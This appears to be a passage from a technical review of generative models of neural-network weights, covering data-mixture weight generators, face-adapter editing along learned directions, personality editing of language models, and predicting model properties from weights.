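Part of the generator's job is simple, since Biggs and colleagues report that a quadratic formula in the five proportions accounts for 95% of the variation along the five largest PCA directions. The obvious alternative to a flow model is to compute a code from that formula and decode it into weights. The paper is inconsistent about whether the quadratic row in the table does this. It describes the baseline in one place as decoded weights, and in another as formulas that predict perplexity directly without producing weights. If the second description is right, the generator has outperformed a formula for perplexity, but nobody has compared it with a formula for weights.

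The weighted average needs no fitting. It adds to the trunk the mean displacement d̄_j of each pure domain j, multiplied by the requested proportion π_j:

w(π) = w_trunk + Σ_j π_j d̄_j

This did worse than leaving the trunk unchanged, which is surprising because other researchers use nearly the same calculation to choose training mixtures. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, explain why the calculation can work. Over a short stretch of training, the weights move in proportion to the gradient, and the gradient for a mixture is the weighted average of the gradients for its parts.

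Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the losses for two domains are ½(w − 1)² and ½ · 9w². After one small step of size η, the model trained on the first domain is at η and the model trained on the second is still at 0, so their average is η/2. One step on an equal mixture of the domains also leads to η/2. If training continues to convergence, the two models end at 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5, but the mixture's best weight is 0.1. The average misses the best weight because the second domain's loss curves more sharply and should count for more.

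For this reason, Wang, Tian and colleagues train the models they merge only briefly. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead keep half of each model's training data general. They compared merged models with 96 models, each with 1.7 billion weights, that had trained on the actual mixtures. The benchmark scores of the merged and trained models had a rank correlation of 0.81, but the merged models reached only 68% of the trained models' scores in mathematics. Averaging can thus rank mixtures well while getting the level of performance wrong. The pure-domain copies in the GPT-2 zoo trained on no general text after the trunk, and the perplexity error measures only the level, so the weighted average's poor result in the table doesn't show that it misses the trend.

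### Whether the generator learned a distribution

A generator that ignores the randomness of training can have the same average error as one that reproduces it. Suppose that models trained on one mixture of data have a perplexity of 19 or 21 with equal probability, depending on the seed. A generator that always produces a model with a perplexity of 20 is off by 1 every time. A generator that produces 19 or 21 with equal probability has the right distribution, but it is off by 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average error is also 1.

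Biggs and colleagues therefore also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure for forecasts:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the perplexity of the real model, and X and X′ are the perplexities of two independently generated ones. Lower scores are better. The second term lowers the score when the generated perplexities are more spread out. In the example, this term is 0 for the first generator and ½ for the second, so their scores are 1 and 0.5. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) notes that the score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score.

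To judge the generator's CRPS, they compared it with the score for drawing models from the whole zoo regardless of mixture:

skill = 1 − CRPS_generator / CRPS_zoo

A skill of 0 means that knowing the mixture did not help. The generator's skill was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.60 at the three sizes. It was around 0.7 on blends and below 0.15 on a typical pure domain. The generator clearly uses the mixture, but so does retrieval. A retrieved model is a single point, so its CRPS equals its error, and retrieval would have a skill of about 0.3 if the two errors are on the same scale.

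Other tests show that the generator has not learned the distribution of weights for each mixture. For models with 124 million weights, the codes it produces for one mixture are only about two-thirds as spread out as those of real copies. At every model size, a classifier correctly told generated codes from real ones in 40 of 41 test cases, compared with about half expected from guessing.

The generated models' perplexity also varies too little with the requested data mix. A real model's perplexity on a domain falls as that domain's share of the training data rises. For generated models, this slope was on average 54% as steep at 51 million weights and 42% as steep at 355 million. For books, it was 12% to 23% as steep. The failures on pure domains may explain some of the difference, because they strongly affect the slopes.

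Biggs and colleagues also ran the rank-based copying test that Zeng and colleagues had used. The scores ranged from −2.7 to 2.6 for the smallest models and from 1.9 to 4.0 for the largest, so the test did not detect copying. However, each test had only four to nine held-out models, and a perfect copier could not have scored below about −5. The distances between codes are better evidence. Generated codes were 0.73 to 0.94 times as far from the nearest training code as training codes were from one another, whereas the ratio for HyperDiffusion was 0.06.

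Real and generated models both scored between 25% and 27% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage. Guessing gives 25%, so the reported parity means little.

### What the generator adds

The findings about how training data shapes weights all come from comparing the weight vectors directly. The generator adds the ability to produce a working model for a data blend that nobody has trained a model on. Biggs and colleagues requested 41 mixtures on a path from an equal blend to pure French. The generator returned 41 different models whose perplexity on French changed gradually, while retrieval jumped between five trained models. Both methods ended at nearly the same perplexity.

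The other addition is a way to infer a model's training mixture. A flow model can calculate how probable a trained model's code is under each of the 85 mixtures. For 94% to 97% of held-out models, the code was most probable under the correct mixture, whereas guessing would be right about 1% of the time. This is useful to know, but a simple regression from codes to mixtures might recover the mixture too, because the largest PCA directions follow it closely.

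All of these results depend on a compression that used every model, including those held out from the generator, so the combination that produces a generated model can include the held-out model itself. This probably matters little for a blend, since removing one model in 100 would hardly change the main directions. But Biggs and colleagues found that models left out of the compression end up displaced much farther than the others, so the errors of 4.1% to 5.1% are a best case. The held-out requests also differ little from the training examples, because each is a point in a four-dimensional space that 80 blends already cover fairly evenly. The generator cannot accept a request for a new language or a new kind of text, which would be a much harder test.

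### Larger and more varied zoos

A tightly controlled zoo lets researchers attribute differences between models to their training data, but it also limits what a generator can learn. Falk and colleagues tested how the size and variety of a zoo affect SANE, the autoencoder that processes a network in pieces. They trained it on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or both, and measured the accuracy of the networks it generated, without fine-tuning them.

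| Zoo | Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 100 | 30.2% | 14.9% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 100 | 18.5% | 8.1% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 200 | 60.1% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 55.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% |
| Both | 200 | 62.5% | 32.0% | 49.5% |

The paper reports an average gain of 29.65 points from combining zoos, but that figure compares 200 models with 100. When both sides have 200 models, variety adds about 6 points, so most of the improvement comes from the larger number of models. In further tests with 50 to 300 models, adding more classifiers for a single dataset stopped helping sooner than adding varied ones, and variety hurt when the zoo was too small.

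In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) did not control how the models differed. They downloaded 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face, with 171 billion weights in total, and trained one autoencoder on all of them. Nearly a third of the models had names that did not indicate their architecture, and half of all the models had no information about their training data.

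The amount of training data again mattered a great deal. Sampled ResNet-18s scored 40.7% on CIFAR-10 when the autoencoder had learned from the full collection, and 31.4% when it had learned only from 2,000 vision transformers, a very different architecture. When it had learned only from 360 ResNets, they scored 10.7%, about the same as guessing. The ResNets supplied less than a tenth as many weights as the transformers, so this result doesn't show that similar architectures are unhelpful. When the researchers cut the transformer data to a comparable amount, accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to about the level of guessing.

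The autoencoder also generated weights for 25 architectures. After one epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet, these networks averaged 45.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for networks trained from scratch. However, the sampling for each architecture began from a published network of that type, and the generated networks performed at or slightly above chance before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the published networks after adding a similar amount of noise would have shown whether the autoencoder contributed anything beyond degraded copies of them.

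The lack of control also made it harder to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the test accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers from the autoencoder's codes. The R² was 0.92 when the autoencoder was trained on laboratory-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 0.69 when it was trained on the Hugging Face collection.

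## Editing models along directions in a learned weight space

Biggs and colleagues could request a GPT-2 model with more French in its training data because they had planned how their models would differ. A related idea is to shift an existing model's weights in a fixed direction so that one trait changes and everything else stays the same.

In the best-known attempt, *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on one face at a time to produce about 65,000 adapters. They then looked for directions in the adapters' weights that correspond to traits such as gender or a beard. They call the resulting space weights2weights, or w2w.

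### A Gaussian model of face adapters

The base model is Realistic Vision, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion tuned for photographic portraits. Each adapter began with one photograph from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "male" or "bald". Another model generated ten images of the person in the photograph. Dravid and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on those images, so that a made-up word in the prompt would produce that person's face. Each adapter has rank 1 and modifies only attention layers, so it has 99,648 numbers.

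They flattened every adapter into a vector and applied PCA, which writes an adapter as

w = w̄ + Σ_k β_k v_k

where w̄ is the average adapter, the v_k are the directions along which the adapters vary most, and the β_k are coefficients. To sample a new adapter, they drew each β_k from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that coefficient in the zoo.

This is about as simple as a generative model of weights can be. It contains no neural network and describes the zoo by an average, a set of directions and the spread along each. PCA makes the coefficients uncorrelated across the zoo, so drawing them separately ignores only dependence other than linear correlation. Dravid and colleagues plotted the first three coefficients, and each looked roughly normal. They saw no sign of dependence between any pair.

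The model is also too small to copy its zoo. With 1,000 components, it stores about 100 million numbers, 65 times fewer than the roughly 6.5 billion in the 65,000 adapters. The generators that Zeng and colleagues found to copy their training data were all larger than that data. This model's samples are blends of the zoo's adapters, as with any PCA decoding.

The sampled adapters produced realistic faces that stayed consistent across images. Dravid and colleagues showed several beside faces from the most similar training adapters. The people were clearly different, although they shared features such as a jawline or facial hair. This comparison used only example images and did not measure distances to held-out adapters, as a copying test would.

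Sampling is easier here than in most of the zoos described earlier because the base model can already draw convincing faces, so a sampled adapter only has to select one. The adapters differ mainly in which face they learned. The Gaussian therefore describes how faces vary, as recorded in the weights of one image model, and gives little information about how the results of training vary when the data stay the same.

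It is slightly surprising that PCA works on the separate factors B and A, since (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same update but cancel when averaged. The adapters probably ended up with consistent signs, as they would if every run had started from the same A. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by converting each update to a standard form before predicting an adapter's properties.

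### From labels to directions

The PCA directions themselves are hard to use for editing because each one mixes several traits. The first appears to change age, hair color and hairstyle together, and the second changes gender and skin tone. Dravid and colleagues therefore used the CelebA labels. For each attribute, they took the first 1,000 coefficients z_i of every adapter and its label y_i, and found the direction n that minimizes

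Σ_i (n · z_i − y_i)²

They converted n back into a direction in weight space and edited an adapter by adding a multiple of it:

w_edit = w + αn

An alternative to least squares is to subtract the average adapter without the trait from the average adapter with it, but the difference can also pick up correlated traits. Suppose each adapter has two coordinates, where the first is 1 for a male face and the second is 1 for a beard, and the zoo contains (0, 0) twice, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The average of the three beardless adapters is (1/3, 0), and subtracting it from the bearded adapter gives (2/3, 1). Adding that to a woman's adapter would make her face more masculine as well as bearded. Least squares gives (0, 1), which changes only the beard.

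Least squares can separate the two traits because the zoo includes a man without a beard. If both men had beards, the two coordinates would always match, and we could not tell from the data which one matters. Dravid and colleagues did not compare their directions with simple differences of averages, so we do not know how much the regression helps in practice.

They compared w2w face edits with adding the attribute to the prompt, as in "chubby person", and with Concept Sliders, which trains a separate adapter for each attribute from contrasting text prompts. The identity score uses a face-recognition network to measure how similar the faces are before and after the edit. LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. The caption score measures how well the new image matches a description of the edit.

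| Measure | Edit | Prompting | Concept Sliders | w2w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (higher is better) | Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| | Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| | Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | Gender | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| | Chubby | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | Narrow eyes | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Caption match (higher is better) | Gender | 1.98 | 3.50 | 4.13 |
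| | Chubby | 1.12 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| | Narrow eyes | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

A method that changed nothing would get perfect identity and LPIPS scores, so those scores mean little without the caption-match score. W2w does best or nearly best on all three measures. In a 25-person study, participants preferred its edits to those of Concept Sliders 72% of the time and to those made by prompting 87% of the time. W2w can also apply several edits to one face, and its edits left other people and animals in the picture largely unchanged.

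The test faces were new to the model. Dravid and colleagues held out 100 people, which meant removing about 1,000 adapters because the same celebrity can appear in many CelebA photographs. But the comparison is uneven in another way, since w2w learned from tens of thousands of labeled adapters, while the version of Concept Sliders they used needs only text.

The average similarity between pairs of directions also fell as the zoo grew. With few adapters, the directions for "young" and "bald", or "male" and "beard", were fairly similar. We would expect this drop from the toy example, because a larger zoo contains more of the unusual combinations that separate two traits.

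Dravid and colleagues applied the same method to 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car, and showed edits such as enlarging a golden retriever or turning a red van into a sports car. These zoos are too small for the classifiers alone to count as evidence, because with 120 adapters and more than 100 components, some direction will fit almost any labeling of the breeds. The evidence that the directions are meaningful is that the edited images look right.

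### Recovering a face from one photograph

The same space helps fit an adapter to a new person. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single photograph adjusts all 99,648 numbers and tends to reproduce that photograph or produce the wrong face. Dravid and colleagues instead adjusted only the first 10,000 PCA coefficients, a method they call inversion. On 100 faces from a different collection, inversion had an identity score of 0.64, compared with 0.43 for fine-tuning on the same photograph and 0.69 for fine-tuning on several images of the person. Inversion took 55 seconds, while both kinds of fine-tuning took 200 seconds or more.

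Celeb-Basis and IP-Adapter FaceID, two existing methods that also need only one photograph, scored 0.60 and 0.62. These scores are close to w2w's 0.64, given a reported spread of about 0.02, but people in a separate study strongly preferred the w2w images.

The space helps because it rules out most adapters that would fit the photograph but not the person. With 1,000 coefficients, the adapter did not capture the face consistently, and with 20,000 it overfitted the photograph. Part of the improvement could come from having fewer numbers to adjust. Fitting the photograph with 10,000 random directions would test this, but Dravid and colleagues did not report doing so. However, they found that identity scores rose when they built the space from more adapters. This supports their view that the zoo supplies useful knowledge about faces, though a very small zoo also provides fewer coefficients.

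Inversion can only return faces that the space contains. Inverting a painting or a cartoon produced a realistic person with similar features. For people with attributes that are rare in the model zoo, inversion returned the nearest face the space could represent. *EigenLoRAx (2025)* applies a similar restriction more broadly. It finds the main directions among existing adapters for one base model and approximates new adapters as combinations of them.

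### What a nonlinear latent adds

A linear method already does a lot with these adapters, so a neural network needs to do more to be useful. In *Adapters as Data* (November 2026), Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues tested whether one does. They trained a SANE-based autoencoder on adapters from the same zoo, without labels. Where possible, they performed each operation on both the autoencoder's latent codes and the raw weights, a more direct control than most studies of weight generators include.

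The autoencoder compresses each adapter by only about 20%, from 99,648 weights to a latent of 79,872 numbers. Its training set contained 5,734 adapters.

To sample new faces, they first drew each latent coordinate separately from a normal distribution fitted to the training latents. The resulting faces were well formed but nearly identical, probably because traits are spread over many coordinates that vary together. Suppose 100 coordinates always equal one another and each has a standard deviation of 1 across adapters. Their average then also has a standard deviation of 1. If we draw the coordinates separately, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a trait that depends on it hardly varies between the sampled faces.

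They then applied PCA to the latents and sampled the coefficients, as w2w does with raw weights. The resulting faces clearly differed in age, gender and hair. The nonlinear latent therefore needed the same linear model on top of it to generate varied faces. The 256 components they used account for only 40.9% of the latent variance, so the samples are still less varied than the real adapters.

Editing worked about equally well in the latent space and the raw weight space. For each attribute, they fitted a direction by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Moving along the "bald" direction in either space made a face's hairline recede gradually until the head was bald. Only 2.5% of the adapters are labeled "bald", or about 140 of those used for training.

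Some attributes were much easier to edit than others. Grävinghoff and colleagues scored each direction by how often it ranked a held-out adapter with the attribute above one without it. "Male" and "eyeglasses" scored highest and gave the clearest edits, while "oval face" scored lower and its edit barely changed anything. The "male" edit changed hair length, jawline and facial hair together.

Random noise damaged the latent adapters less than the raw ones. The noise was scaled to the overall standard deviation of each space, so a level of 1 adds noise as large as the typical variation. At 0.75, most of the raw adapters no longer produced faces, but the latent ones still produced recognizable people. At 1, the raw adapters produced only noise, while the latent ones usually produced a distorted or different face.

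This robustness is useful for a generator that makes small errors, since errors in raw weights can easily break a network. But it seems closely related to the earlier sampling failure. Drawing every latent coordinate independently gave almost the same face each time, which means that independent noise has little effect on the decoder's output. Most of the noise added to a real adapter's latent would then have little effect too.

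A linear method might withstand noise too. Random noise spreads evenly over all 99,648 dimensions, so projecting a noisy adapter onto 10,000 PCA directions would remove about 90% of the squared noise. This would reduce a noise level of 0.75 to about 0.24, and raw adapters were still broadly recognizable at 0.5. The remaining noise would lie in directions that affect the face, so the result might be a different person. Grävinghoff and colleagues did not test this projection. They compared the autoencoder only with unprotected weights.

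The autoencoder also introduces errors, and passing an adapter through it once changes the resulting image by an average LPIPS of about 0.22. W2w's edit of a person's eyes changed the image by 0.19, so reconstruction alone can have as large an effect as a small edit, although the two experiments used different images. After ten passes the difference grew to 0.36, but the faces remained recognizable. Projecting onto PCA directions causes no such drift, because repeating the projection changes nothing further. Hao, Xu and colleagues cite this kind of loss in *LoFA* (2025) as a reason to predict complete adapters instead of compressed ones.

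One autoencoder also learned to represent adapters of rank 1 and rank 2 together. A rank-2 adapter has twice as many numbers, so every matrix had enough space for rank 2, and the unused half was marked as padding. The error on rank-1 adapters rose from 0.22 to 0.29, and the error on rank-2 adapters was 0.35. Grävinghoff and colleagues argue that representations with a fixed number of dimensions cannot naturally handle mixed ranks. But a rank-1 adapter is a rank-2 adapter whose second part is zero, so one could pad the raw weights in the same way before applying PCA. It is an open question whether the autoencoder would beat that simple approach.

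### How well the data determine a direction

*Adapters as Data* also reports that the zoo's 64,974 adapters represent only 9,256 people, with a median of six adapters each. Multiple adapters for one person can still be useful, because the photographs may show different ages or hairstyles. But the zoo has far fewer independent examples than its adapter count suggests.

Grävinghoff and colleagues split the data by adapter instead of by person, so the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. If they chose their adapters at random, each adapter in the zoo had about a 9% chance of being used for training. If someone in the test set has six adapters, there is then about a 37% chance that at least one of the other five was used for training. A direction could score well partly by encoding the identities of people in the training set, and Grävinghoff and colleagues acknowledge that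 this makes their scores optimistic. The w2w edits avoid this problem because Dravid and colleagues split their data by person.

A deeper problem is that the training data don't determine a unique direction for each label, because each direction has 79,872 coefficients but was fitted to only 5,734 adapters. Any vector perpendicular to all the training latents can be added to a direction without changing its predictions on the training data. There are more than 74,000 independent vectors of this kind, so many directions fit the "bald" label equally well. Ridge regression chooses one with small coefficients. That direction works when applied, but another that fits equally well could produce a different edit.

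The w2w fit has a unique answer, with 65,000 adapters and only 1,000 unknowns, or about nine examples per unknown if we count each person once. But the answer depends on how many components we keep. For "goatee", a direction fitted with 100 components relied on false cues such as skin color, while one fitted with 10,000 could also change eye color or clothes. Dravid and colleagues chose 1,000 because the edits looked best.

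Another limit is that the method can only find directions for attributes that someone has labeled. Grävinghoff and colleagues point out that several CelebA attributes are judgments by the people who labeled the photographs. A direction for such an attribute partly reflects those people's opinions. *SliderSpace (2025)* needs no labels. It looks for independent directions that capture the main ways in which an image model's outputs for one prompt vary, but someone still has to look at the images to decide what each direction means.

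### Why directions do not transfer between base models

All the face adapters modify the same base model, and the directions would probably be useless for an unrelated one. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, studied adapters for seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture. Adapters trained separately on the same task and base tended to move the weights in partly similar directions, while those for different bases were nearly orthogonal.

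Their explanation uses a symmetry like the reordering of hidden neurons. An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k through their dot product. Reordering the coordinates of both vectors in the same way, or flipping the signs of the same coordinates in both, leaves that product unchanged. Each separately trained base model can therefore have its own arbitrary coordinate order and signs, and an adapter has to match those of its base.

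Let C be the cosine similarity between adapters for two bases. If the arrangements are independent and uniformly random, and training treats all of them alike, Kawamoto and colleagues prove that C averages zero and that

E[C²] ≤ Σ_b w_b w′_b / d_b

where b runs over the attention heads' blocks of weights, d_b is the width of a head, and w_b and w′_b are the shares of each adapter's squared size that lie in block b. For a model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a head width of 64, with the updates spread evenly, the typical similarity is at most about 0.007.

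As a result, they could add adapters trained for different base models and use the same sum with every base. Each model kept nearly the accuracy it had with its own adapter, as though the other adapters in the sum had no effect. By the same reasoning, the w2w direction for "bald" would probably do nothing useful in an image model trained from scratch with different random initial weights.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analyzed more than 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, and found that, within an architecture, a few directions in each layer account for most of the variation in the weights. They argue that this holds regardless of initialization or task. Their mathematical results give conditions for estimating a shared subspace accurately, but do not prove that one exists.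 Even if two models vary along the same few directions, they may need different movements within them to produce the same change in behavior.

### Similar tests on language models

Researchers have edited language models by moving their weights along a line, without fitting a distribution over weights. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models (2022)* used two fine-tuned versions of one model, one for positive and one for negative sentiment. Moving from the negative model's weights to the positive model's made positive text steadily more likely, with no drop in performance in between. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation (2024)* interpolated between pairs of adapters for opposite extremes of several writing styles.

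Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied this approach to personality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, separately on ten sets of dialogues, one showing a high level and one a low level of each of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the original weights from those of each fine-tuned model gave ten directions. They added each direction to the original weights at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, gave the edited models a personality questionnaire, and had another language model score the answers.

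The strength of the edit correlated above 0.9 with the questionnaire score for the trait. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. When Sun and colleagues combined all five traits in one model, the best version of their method had an average correlation of 0.65 between the requested and measured levels. Describing the personality in the prompt gave 0.83. On a second measure, which looked for signs of the traits in the model's writing, the two methods were about equal (0.30 and 0.29).

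Each of these directions comes from a single fine-tuned model, so it includes everything that changed during training, including changes unrelated to the trait. A zoo with many models per trait could help separate those changes from the trait itself, as the larger zoo of faces did, but the personality experiment shows that useful editing does not need such a zoo. The directions still worked in Korean and image-reading models, but both were built on the same Llama model, so this is consistent with the findings on CLIP.

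Other studies apply PCA to collections of language-model adapters. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives (2026)* found that adapters trained on different personality traits are well separated on a two-dimensional PCA map. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance (2026)* analyzed 18 adapters trained on human preferences, some of which had been reversed. The reversed preferences concerned harmlessness for one group of adapters and helpfulness for the other. The first PCA component explained 20.6% of the variance and separated the two groups perfectly, and the second mostly followed the amount of training.

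With 18 adapters and about 352 million numbers in each, someone who knew the labels could almost always find a direction that separates any two groups. PCA does not use the labels, which makes the separation it found more interesting. But a component that separates two groups may also reflect differences unrelated to the behavior of interest, so one would still need to move a model along it and test what changes.

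*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct (2025)* compared the main directions of safety training with the changes from later fine-tuning on useful and harmful data, and concluded that safety has no linear subspace of its own. If so, shifting a model along its safety directions would also affect other abilities.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mostly Reading* that weights can be clearly organized without being useful in the expected way. They trained 150 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article from one of six subject areas. On average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbors came from its own subject, compared with 16% expected by chance. When they trained an adapter on one article's text and another article's questions, its position followed the text.

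Pulici and colleagues then tested whether closeness in weight space could identify an adapter that helps the model recall facts from a given article. For each of 30 articles, they removed its own adapter and chose the nearest of 120 others. The chosen adapter came from the right subject in 26 cases. Without seeing the article, the model filled in 43.5% of its missing facts with the nearest adapter, 41.5% with random adapters, 42.2% with no adapter and 50.7% with the article's own adapter. The researchers note that 30 articles are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The uncertainty interval for the nearest adapter's advantage over a random one extends to about four fifths of the advantage of the article's own adapter.

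## What can be read from weights without a generative model

Researchers can find out what data a network learned from, or how accurate it is, without generating any weights. They can collect networks for which they know the answer, fit a predictor to their weights, and apply it to other networks. To be useful for understanding trained models, a weight generator has to do better than such a predictor or do something a predictor can't.

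### Densities and direct predictors

A generator can help answer such questions if it also provides a density, a function p(w | a) that measures how probable the weights w are among networks with property a. Bayes' rule turns densities into a prediction:

p(a | w) = p(w | a) p(a) / p(w)

Here p(a) is the share of networks that have the property. A direct predictor learns p(a | w) without modeling the weights.

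Suppose each network has one weight, and half of the networks come from each of two optimizers. Weights from optimizer A are normally distributed around 1 and weights from optimizer B around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 2.5 is 2.7 times as probable under B as under A, so Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. A direct predictor gets the same answer from the formula

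log(odds of B) = 2w − 4

The formula has two parameters, while the densities have three (two means and a standard deviation). This difference grows quickly with the number of weights. If the weights of both groups of networks are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds are a linear function of the weights. For a Small CNN Zoo network with 4,970 weights, the direct predictor has 4,971 parameters, while the densities have about 12.4 million, nearly all of which describe how the weights vary together.

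Densities have advantages too. They can be fitted to unlabeled networks, which are easier to collect than labeled ones. They can also flag an unusual network, such as one that someone has tampered with, without training on examples of tampering.

### Accuracy and training settings

Predicting a network's properties directly from its weights worked well early on. Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers from 56 statistics of their weights, with an R² of 0.98. Eilertsen and colleagues recovered training settings such as the optimizer.

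Some of their classifiers read only a short run of consecutive weights, which made it possible to compare networks of different sizes and to find where in a network each training setting affects the weights. The initialization scheme was the easiest setting to recognize. The training dataset affected the convolutional layers more than the deepest layers, and most of the differences between optimizers were in the bias weights of the convolutional layers.

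The distribution of test accuracy among the networks Eilertsen and colleagues collected had two peaks, one for networks that learned and one for networks that mostly didn't. If accuracy in the Small CNN Zoo is similarly split, some of the R² of 0.98 comes from distinguishing failed networks from successful ones, which is easier than ranking good networks.

### Adapters and fine-tuned models

W2T, the method of Han and colleagues, removes the ambiguity in an adapter's factors B and A by rewriting each update as

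BA = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where u_k and v_k are vectors of length 1 and σ_k is the strength of component k. Two small matrix decompositions produce this form without ever computing the full matrix BA. A transformer then reads the components.

Han and colleagues trained W2T on collections of adapters for an image generator and for the language model Llama-3.2-3B. W2T predicted how well adapters do on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, using only the adapters' weights. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the real scores and were off by 0.32 points on average. The rank correlation was 0.75 for a convolutional network that read the raw factors and 0.94 for GLNet, an earlier method that builds the ambiguity into its architecture.

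W2T was less reliable at identifying an adapter's training data. For adapters trained on celebrity faces, it ranked an adapter with a given attribute above one without it about 90% of the time, as did GLNet. For adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, the figure was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Han and colleagues also used the version of W2T trained on ARC-Easy scores to search a mixed pool for adapters similar to a given one. This search averaged 65.7 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for ranking by cosine similarity of the raw weights. But for adapters trained on math problems, ranking by raw weights scored higher (33.4 versus 25.0). Raw distance may therefore be too weak a baseline for generators that target unseen tasks, and these generators should have to beat retrieval that uses a good similarity measure.

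Complete fine-tuned models are harder to read because they all look much like their base model. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors on image models fine-tuned from a shared base. The predictors had to tell whether a given class of images was in a model's fine-tuning data. They multiply one weight matrix W by a few learned vectors, called probes, and pass the results to a small network. Shin and colleagues changed only the input, replacing W with its displacement from the base model, W − W_base. In another version, they subtracted a learned reference matrix instead, which started as the average of the training models.

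The table gives accuracies in percent for four base models. ProbeX and MVProbe are earlier methods that probe the raw weights.

| Method | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (Unterthiner and colleagues) | 65.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ProbeX | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| MVProbe | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Displacement from the base model | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
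| Displacement from a learned reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

On three of the four base models, the weight statistics that predicted accuracy so well predict which classes were in a model's data little better than guessing, assuming each model's data included about half of the classes. Fine-tuning probably changes a layer's mean and percentiles too little to show which ones the model saw.

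Subtracting a fixed matrix adds no information. It shifts the probe results of every model by the same amount, and the small network could learn to undo the shift. The improvement must come from making the differences between models easier to learn. For example, subtracting 100 from the weights 100.1 and 99.9 leaves 0.1 and −0.1, which are much easier to tell apart during training. Biggs and colleagues studied displacements from a shared trunk for the same reason. A generator fitted to raw weights also has difficulty learning these small differences, so a comparison with a direct predictor would be fair only if both subtracted the same reference.

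### Whether a reader tracks the function

A predictor may be accurate on its own model zoo because it detects side effects of a training recipe rather than what the networks compute. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing a network's weights without changing its function. If the predictor's output changes, that output depends on something other than the function.

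Cha and colleagues used neural fields, small networks that each encode one picture, as HyperDiffusion's networks each encode one 3D object. The task is to identify the picture from the weights. One set of fields encoded six kinds of shape and another encoded handwritten digits. Cha and colleagues reordered the neurons, scaled each one by a random power of 2 between 1/16 and 16, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. Because the fields use ReLU, the picture stays the same.

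The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this change. Guessing gives about 17% for shapes and 10% for digits.

| What the reader uses | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Digits, before | Digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 96.7 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 11.5 |
| Weight statistics, scales normalized | 97.5 | 97.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Neurons as an unordered set | 96.7 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 20.0 |
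| Neurons as an unordered set, scales normalized | 95.0 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| The field's output at 81 points | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

The reader that ignored neuron order failed almost completely after the change, so handling one symmetry does not protect against another. Normalizing each neuron's scale fixed the problem with almost no drawback. However, a reader can be unaffected by such changes and still perform poorly, as the digit results for normalized statistics show.

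Ordinary training would rarely produce weights rescaled by such large factors, so the readers' original accuracy can still be real. But these failures show that this accuracy was weak evidence that the readers recognized the function. For some questions, a reader can legitimately depend on the exact weights. For example, if two networks trained with different optimizers compute the same function, only their weights could reveal which optimizer produced which.

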